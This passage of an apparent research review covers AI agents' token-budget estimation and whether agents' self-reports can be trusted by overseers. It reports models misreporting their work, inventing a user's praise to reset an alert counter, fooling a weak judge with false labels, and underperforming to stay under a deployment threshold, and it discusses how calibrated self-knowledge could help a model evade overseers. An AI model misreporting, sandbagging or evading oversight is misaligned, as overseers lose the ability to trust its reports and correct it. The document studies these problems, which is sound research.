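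A customer-service test suggests that some of the other gains are noise. With the display, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in all four attempts on 28.9% of tasks at a limit of 30 calls and on 36.0% at a limit of 50, although it averaged fewer than seven calls at both limits. These experiments also can't separate the effect of the displayed numbers from that of the instructions. VISTA's display of block sizes is better evidence on this point, since rewording its instructions made little difference.

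Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, in which the model checks each proposed answer against the question and the remaining budget. It then accepts the answer, continues, or abandons the approach and starts again. BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, about twice as many as the plain agent, but cost about $1.10 per question instead of 10 cents. It also did better than running the plain agent repeatedly and taking the most common answer, so the gain didn't come only from spending more. The researchers report that models often underestimate their own consumption, a problem that a display of past use does not solve.

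### Training an agent to keep to a budget

A model may see its correct budget and still manage it poorly. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) showed two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, their total and remaining budget at every turn. The models wrote short programs to carry out requests in simulated apps. The larger model completed 37% of the tasks within a limit of 36 steps, and the smaller one completed 19%. Under token limits, the larger model exceeded the limit on more than half of the tasks.

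Some of these failures could reflect weak programming, so the researchers trained one version only to succeed at the tasks and others to succeed within a stated budget. The version trained only to succeed still overspent often, and it made about one app call per step whatever its budget. The versions trained on budgets learned to combine calls when steps were scarce, making about 1.9 per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The improvement carried over to budgets that were not in the training data and to a different set of assistant tasks. Unlike SelfBudgeter, which learned to choose its own token budget, these models learned to work within a budget they were given.

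The choice of reward affected the success rate. Averaged over the tests, a reward of 1 for success within the budget and 0 for everything else gave a success rate 3.3 percentage points below that of the best reward at each budget. A stricter version that gave −1 for exceeding the budget generally produced the fewest overruns, but its success rate was 6.0 points below the best, perhaps because the models became too cautious near the limit. Cutting off training runs at the limit left the success rate 7.6 points below the best, since the models never experienced the consequences of going over. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 used the −1 penalty to train separate versions of the model for several effort levels, then combined them into one.

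### TokenCast, a predictor outside the model

A harness can use a separate program to predict how many tokens an agent still needs, instead of asking the agent. Ouyang and colleagues' TokenCast, the outside predictor in several earlier comparisons, uses decision trees trained on records of past runs and makes no language-model calls. Its inputs include the words of the task, the token counts of recent calls, tool errors, test results and the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list. Updating the forecast after every call adds a total of 33 milliseconds to a typical coding run of about two minutes.

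TokenCast describes a stretch of work by three quantities: the number of calls (n), the growth of the context (g), and a remainder (b). If the first call reads L tokens, the whole stretch uses nL + b tokens, where b covers the output and the rereading of text added along the way.

In an invented example, the context holds 40,000 tokens, and each call writes 400 tokens and makes the context 2,000 longer. Five calls give n = 5, g = 10,000 and b = 22,000, for a total of 222,000 tokens. The next five calls have the same three numbers, but each rereads the 10,000 tokens added earlier. When TokenCast joins the two stretches, it therefore adds 5 × 10,000 to the sum of the remainders:

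b = 22,000 + 22,000 + 50,000 = 94,000.

The ten calls use 10 × 40,000 + 94,000 = 494,000 tokens. Doubling the first total would give only 444,000 because it leaves out the extra rereading.

In one recorded run, Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document in its first call but failed to save the answer because a file with that name already existed. TokenCast's forecast for the whole task rose from 526,000 to 835,000 tokens. The model needed five more short calls to replace the file and check the result, and each reread about 130,000 tokens. The task used 787,465 tokens in total.

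### Outside predictions and self-estimates compared

Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with the agents' own estimates and with three methods designed to predict the length of a single answer. For each of the 24 combinations of six models and four task sets, they compared TokenCast's error with that of the most accurate alternative. On average, TokenCast's error was 2.2% larger before the work began, but 27.8% smaller when predicting the remaining tokens during the work. The paper's headline improvement of 14.5% averages these two results with forecasts for single calls, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

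Comparing TokenCast with its most accurate rival is a demanding test, since a user wouldn't know in advance which method would be most accurate. The paper's tables imply that before the work began, the average errors of TokenCast and the agent's self-estimates were within 1% of each other, and the agent was more accurate in 13 of the 24 combinations. During the work, TokenCast was more accurate in all 24, with an error about 35% smaller on average.

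Before starting, the agent could inspect the files, while TokenCast had only the task description and its past runs. These advantages apparently offset each other. During the work, both had the record of the run so far, but only TokenCast had learned how similar records usually continued.

TokenCast also gave better ranges than GPT-5.4. Its 90% ranges, predicted before the work began, contained the actual token use 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.4's own. They were more than twice as wide (752,500 tokens compared with 354,300) but still had a better interval score, so the better coverage outweighed the extra width. However, the researchers had widened TokenCast's ranges using separate test runs and left GPT-5.4's as they were. A harness could widen GPT-5.4's ranges in the same way, which might close much of the gap.

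TokenCast's main weakness is unfamiliar work. When the researchers trained it on nine kinds of assistant task and tested it on a tenth, its error in predicting the remaining tokens was 47% larger than the model's own. After it learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% smaller than the model's. A change of harness also reduced its accuracy. With no training runs from the new harness, its predictions were slightly worse than a constant guess before the work began and only 4% better during it.

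### Stopping a run that will exceed its budget

The researchers also used the forecasts to simulate stopping 288 recorded GPT-5.4 coding runs early. After each call, the harness adds the tokens already used to the predicted remainder and stops the run if the sum exceeds the budget. The table gives averages over seven budgets. A run counts as finished if it reached its recorded end, whether or not the repair worked.

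| Method | Runs finished | Tokens per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, no forecast | 59.9% | 215,000 | 151 seconds |
| TokenCast | 59.9% | 173,000 | 123 seconds |
| Model's own estimates | 44.1% | 300,000 | 522 seconds |

TokenCast stopped runs early that would have hit the limit anyway. The average saving was 21.3%, but it fell from 34.6% at the tightest budget to 7.8% at the loosest, where few runs reach the limit. The self-estimates stopped more runs but raised token use. The model used about 166,000 tokens per run on forecasts, more than the 134,000 it used on the work itself. Asking for a forecast only every few calls would use fewer tokens, but the experiment didn't test this.

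The stopping rule is based on a run's compute use, not its chance of success, so it lets a hopeless run continue if it uses little compute and stops a promising one that needs slightly more than its budget. The early stopping simulated by Lin and colleagues relied instead on the model's judgement that it couldn't finish within the limit.

### Combining the three sources

| | Display | Outside predictor | Self-estimate |
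|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens already used | Exact | Taken from the log | Unnecessary if there is a log |
| Total cost before starting | Not supplied | About as accurate as the model | About as accurate as TokenCast |
| Remaining cost during work | Not supplied | Much more accurate, if it has similar past runs | Better on unfamiliar kinds of task |
| Chance of success | Not supplied | Needs a separate predictor | Usually too high |
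| Cost of using it | Small | Milliseconds, after training | Extra model calls |

An agent can sensibly take its past compute use from the log and, once enough similar runs exist, get an estimate of its remaining use from an outside predictor. The model's own estimate is most useful for new kinds of work, where there are no runs to learn from yet. In the opening example, the agent also needs a better estimate of its chance of success, because it would still start a losing task if only its compute estimate were corrected.

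An outside predictor may also depend on what the model reports. One of TokenCast's most informative inputs during the work was the number of unfinished items on the to-do list, which the agent writes itself. A model's plan may therefore reveal more about the remaining work than its token estimate does. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test whether adding the model's own forecast to these inputs would reduce the error further. If it did, the forecast would contain useful information that the predictor had not found in the records, even though the forecast alone is less accurate.

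## Self-reports as evidence for overseers

At the end of a task, an agent usually reports which files it changed, which tests it ran and what it left undone. It may also explain why it chose one approach over another. An overseer (the user, developer or monitoring team responsible for the agent) can check the statements about files and tests against the log, but can't determine from the log why the agent made a choice or whether it held something back. Some researchers hope that a model's accuracy about checkable facts can justify some trust in its stated reasons.

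### Error, invention and deliberate misreporting

Suppose an agent finishes a repair and reports that all 48 tests passed. If the log shows a test run with two failures that the agent misread, the report is an error. If the log shows no test run, the agent may have invented the result because reports on finished repairs usually include one. The report is deliberate misreporting if the agent registered that the tests failed or never ran and reported success anyway.

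Comparing the model's report with the log shows that the report is false in all these cases. It also shows whether the model misdescribed a real event or reported one that never happened. It can't show whether the misreporting was deliberate, because the log contains the same commands and the same false statement whether the model knew the tests had failed or misread the output.

The harness can also keep a copy of the context, which shows whether the test output was still there when the model wrote its report. If compaction had removed it, the model may only have guessed at the missing output. The model's reasoning sometimes reveals more. In an example from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should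 approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. From the word counts alone, this would look like ordinary miscounting.

A model's activations are another source of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that analyses of the model's internals found "knowing fabrication", as in earlier models. Few overseers can run such analyses, which require access to the activations.

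### How often agents misdescribe their work

The same system card describes a classifier, "Lying about its own work", that screened training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In environments shared by the earliest and latest models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

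A contradiction doesn't establish intent, despite the classifier's name, so the count may include errors and inventions. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably missed others. The episodes also come from training, where tasks may differ from customers' work.

Another test produced far higher rates. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's rate here is about 140 times its rate in the training episodes, so the two measurements evidently cover very different situations. Neither gives the rate an ordinary user should expect, but both suggest that newer Claude models misdescribe their work less often.

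Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model, in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scored the results. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim that a task was complete or verified when it wasn't. These scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the choice of scenarios affects how high they are. The judge was also a Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges limited coverage of very long jobs, where a model may have to report on work that is no longer in its context.

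In one case from Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1 had to keep a simple count of consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. The log shows that nobody sent the message, but it doesn't show why the model invented it. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this sort in fewer than 0.001% of the completions it monitored.

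False reports of success can also arise without intent to mislead. Kaddour and colleagues collected reviews and forecasts in which 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. Mistakes that mostly favour the model are therefore poor evidence of deliberate misreporting.

### From checkable to uncheckable reports

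The argument for extending trust beyond checkable reports has three premises:

1. Operational facts, such as token counts and test results, have known true values.
2. Developers can train models to report these facts, or test whether they do.
3. The resulting accuracy or honesty carries over to reports that nobody can check.

The argument goes back to Perez and Long (2023), who asked in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* whether AI systems might have experiences or desires that matter morally. They considered existing models' statements about this unreliable, because such statements may imitate human writing or reflect what developers rewarded. They proposed training a model on many questions about itself with known answers, such as which tools it can use or how accurately it answers questions on some topic. Researchers would then test the model on whole categories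 of question left out of training. Success on categories quite unlike the training ones would give some reason to trust the model's answers about desires.

The proposal includes precautions against a model answering correctly without introspecting. Developers would remove text about the model's design from its training data and prevent it from estimating its ability by writing out many answers. They would also train a control model on similar questions that aren't about itself. For example, if the first model learns to state its own average accuracy on a mathematics test, the control learns to state the average accuracy on that test. The difference between the two models' answers about desires would then measure what the training in self-knowledge had added. Perez and Long were not confident that self-reports could become reliable enough to be useful.

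Accuracy and honesty might transfer separately from training on operational facts to other self-reports. The context usually shows whether the tests ran, so training a model to report this can make it more willing to report what is in its context, but gives it no practice in inspecting its internal state. Training it to forecast its own success might give it that practice if the forecast depends on internal information, but training it to count the tokens in a finished text wouldn't.

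An overseer can also use a good record to estimate how often reports of the same kind are false, even if the accuracy doesn't carry over to other kinds. If an overseer checks 300 randomly chosen reports and finds none false, the rate of false reports is below 1% with about 95% confidence. If the rate were 0.18%, such a check would find no false reports 58% of the time. But the estimate covers only reports that could have been in the sample, which excludes statements about the model's motives.

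Training can also change the preference or behavior that a model reports. Perez and Long point out that rewarding a model both for claiming a preference and for being truthful gives it an incentive to have the preference. The models that learned to set their own token budgets are a simpler case, since training rewarded them for keeping their reasoning close to the number of tokens they had announced.

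### Training models to report their preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report the weights behind their choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. The correct choice was the option with the highest weighted sum.

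Suppose Macbeth judges flats on only two attributes, with a weight of 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height gets 72 − 32 = 40. A second flat that scores 0.5 and 0.1 gets 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth chooses the first flat. The training data contained 50 such choices per character but never the weights.

The researchers then gave the models new choices and estimated the weights the models had learned to use. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights without making a choice, so the models couldn't infer the weights from choices in the context. To test whether training improves the reports, they fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

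| Weights reported | Training on reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled by fine-tuning | No | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled by fine-tuning | Yes | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model's own, for new characters | No | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Model's own, for new characters | Yes | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Before fine-tuning, the models reported weights that hardly correlated with the instilled ones (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the fine-tuned models' results. For comparison, the highest correlation the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

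The last two rows matter most for the argument, because training on instilled weights improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. But the improvement carried over only to a similar task, since the model still had to report five weights for a choice between two options. Plunkett and colleagues did not test other kinds of internal process. The reports about new characters may also come from common sense. A model might use the same general ideas about Jean Valjean both to choose a cereal for him and to report the weights, and no second model predicted those weights for comparison.

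The researchers leave open whether the models introspected at all. Fine-tuning on choices may also have given them a stored disposition to describe those choices correctly. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction between stored self-knowledge and real-time monitoring. An overseer could still use an accurate stored description, but it might go out of date when the model's behaviour changes.

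Two results described earlier give further reason for caution about assuming that skill at self-reporting carries over from one setting to another. Binder's models still couldn't predict an answer's length after training on their own behaviour, and Lin's trained models lost most of their skill at estimating remaining resources on a different task.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's confession method trains honesty more directly. After a model has answered, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task can keep the reward for its answer and also be rewarded for admitting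 that it cheated.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this should favour the truth. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Rewarding the answer alone favours the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might again fool the judge half the time, but admitting it is easy to do and verify. Admitting the trick therefore gets a higher average reward if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

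OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then failing to admit it. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it didn't admit must be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to admit 8.8% of its violations.

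Another experiment used the sentence-length task from the letter example, with a weak judge that was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool this judge with false labels in its answers. The same judge graded its confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every violation. This is direct evidence that a model can report an operational fact honestly in one output after misreporting it in another.

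According to OpenAI, most of the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confessions may therefore reveal deliberate misreporting better than honest error, while a log reveals both but doesn't show which is which.

One follow-up test shows how a confession can leave out a motive. The model had a reason to do badly, because a score above 50% would supposedly prevent its deployment. Confessions appeared to get worse with training, but when Barak and colleagues read them, most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Overseers can check whether answers are wrong, but in ordinary use they couldn't check the motive.

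The experiments were small, and GPT-5 Thinking is now an old model. A confession covers only the questions in its format, so it may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues note that the model can draw on its earlier activations while confessing, but they had not tested whether it describes its own work more accurately than another model's. Without that comparison, its confessions could be based only on a careful reading of the transcript.

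*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden harmful objectives, which suggests that honesty can carry over much further than from instilled to existing preferences. However, researchers can only run this kind of test with objectives they already know about, and a model might not have the same access to an objective that arose unnoticed in ordinary training.

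### False admissions

Confessions can be false too, and a model trained to admit faults might admit some it doesn't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often ordinary models confess to traits that nobody had trained into them, such as making up citations or promoting themselves. Across four traits with 40 questions each, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

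Such confessions can be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model that had learned from a harmless model. When asked directly, it gave a specific confession about maximising engagement and collecting data, although it had no such implanted behaviour. The wording of the question largely determined the details.

False confessions matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden fault and confesses to it 90% of the time. If the other 99 falsely confess 20% of the time, only about 4% of confessions are true, compared with about 27% if they falsely confess 2.5% of the time. An overseer should therefore treat a confession as a reason to investigate, and needs to know how often similar models without the fault confess to it.

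### Honesty where nobody can check

A model can do well on questions about itself by learning the answers in training. If repairs in training usually take about 40 calls, it can report 40 without using any information about the current job. Testing it on categories of question held back from training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the model may answer the new questions from general knowledge about language models. Changing the fact after training is more informative. For example, evaluators can move the model to a harness in which repairs take 80 calls and see whether its reports change to match.

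A model that is truthful only when it expects a check is harder to detect. Whenever someone does check, it earns the same reward as a model that is always truthful, so training on checkable facts can't easily favour one over the other.

Models write about how they will be graded. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 did so in most of the longer coding episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention a grader. In environments that train values and honesty, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic also found awareness of testing in the model's activations that the model hadn't expressed in writing. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when a developer's instructions asked for them and the harm seemed low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish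 that the model is reliable in other settings. These findings make good test results weaker evidence that models are honest about their work when nobody is checking, though they don't show that the models lie.

Developers can make checks harder to anticipate by asking models about facts that look private but can be measured from outside, as Plunkett and colleagues did with the weights. Barak and colleagues propose another approach, in which a judge grades confessions without needing the true answer. Developers could therefore train confessions on every kind of task, including those that don't look like safety tests. But the judge would still reward any account it found convincing, so when a matter can't be checked, a plausible account might be enough to earn the reward.

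A model may also have reasons to misstate its abilities. Perez and Long warn that a system trained to maximise a reward could make false statements about itself to earn that reward, such as claiming it will feel sad unless the user helps. An agent whose budget depends on its own forecast benefits from asking for more than it needs. It can do so without planning to deceive, as the inflated budgets in the SelfBudgeter experiment showed. If high ability brings restrictions, as in the test with the 50% limit, a model has an incentive to appear less capable.

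In Anthropic's interviews with Claude Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the concern the model expressed most often was that it might give positive answers only because it was trained to. Training could have produced that statement too, so the statement can't show whether the answers are reliable.

### Risks of accurate self-knowledge

Better self-knowledge could help a model act against its overseers' wishes. A failed attempt usually alerts the overseers. Suppose a model acts only when it estimates at least a 90% chance of success. If its estimates are inflated and the true chance is 50%, half of its attempts fail and give the overseers evidence. If its estimates are accurate, it makes fewer attempts and no more than about one in ten fails.

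Barkan and colleagues conclude that overconfidence currently limits several such risks, but that calibration could improve quickly. Better calibration would also make misuse by people more dangerous, because an agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid steps that would fail and might reveal the attack. Barkan and colleagues measured calibration on ordinary programming tasks, so their results don't show how well a model would judge its chances against an overseer.

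Perez and Long also warn that a model trained to introspect may learn more about how developers train it and become better at exploiting flaws in that training, although they note that nobody had demonstrated this. They recommend withholding powerful tools from such models, treating their test results with more scepticism, and leaving out of the introspection training any questions about which dangerous behaviours their training fails to discourage.

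Ignorance also causes harm. An agent with no aims of its own can still take on work it will fail at, or report a broken repair as finished. In the job-offer experiment, the models' inflated probabilities made their decisions worse. If a model is nearly always confident, overseers can't use its doubts to decide which work a person should review.

How these harms compare depends on the fact. Knowing that 30,000 tokens remain, or that the tests never ran, helps an agent do its job and gives it little advantage over an overseer who has the same log. Well-calibrated estimates of its chance of success are more useful for acting against overseers, but the agent also needs them to decline work it can't do. It is hard to see how training could make these estimates available for one purpose but not the other.

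A model might become able to estimate its own limits even if its developer avoids training it on self-reports. In Barkan and colleagues' test of short programming tasks, more capable Claude models were already less overconfident. Perez and Long suggest that ordinary training may produce abilities resembling introspection when those abilities help with the task. The developer could then have a model that can estimate its limits but was never trained to report them honestly.
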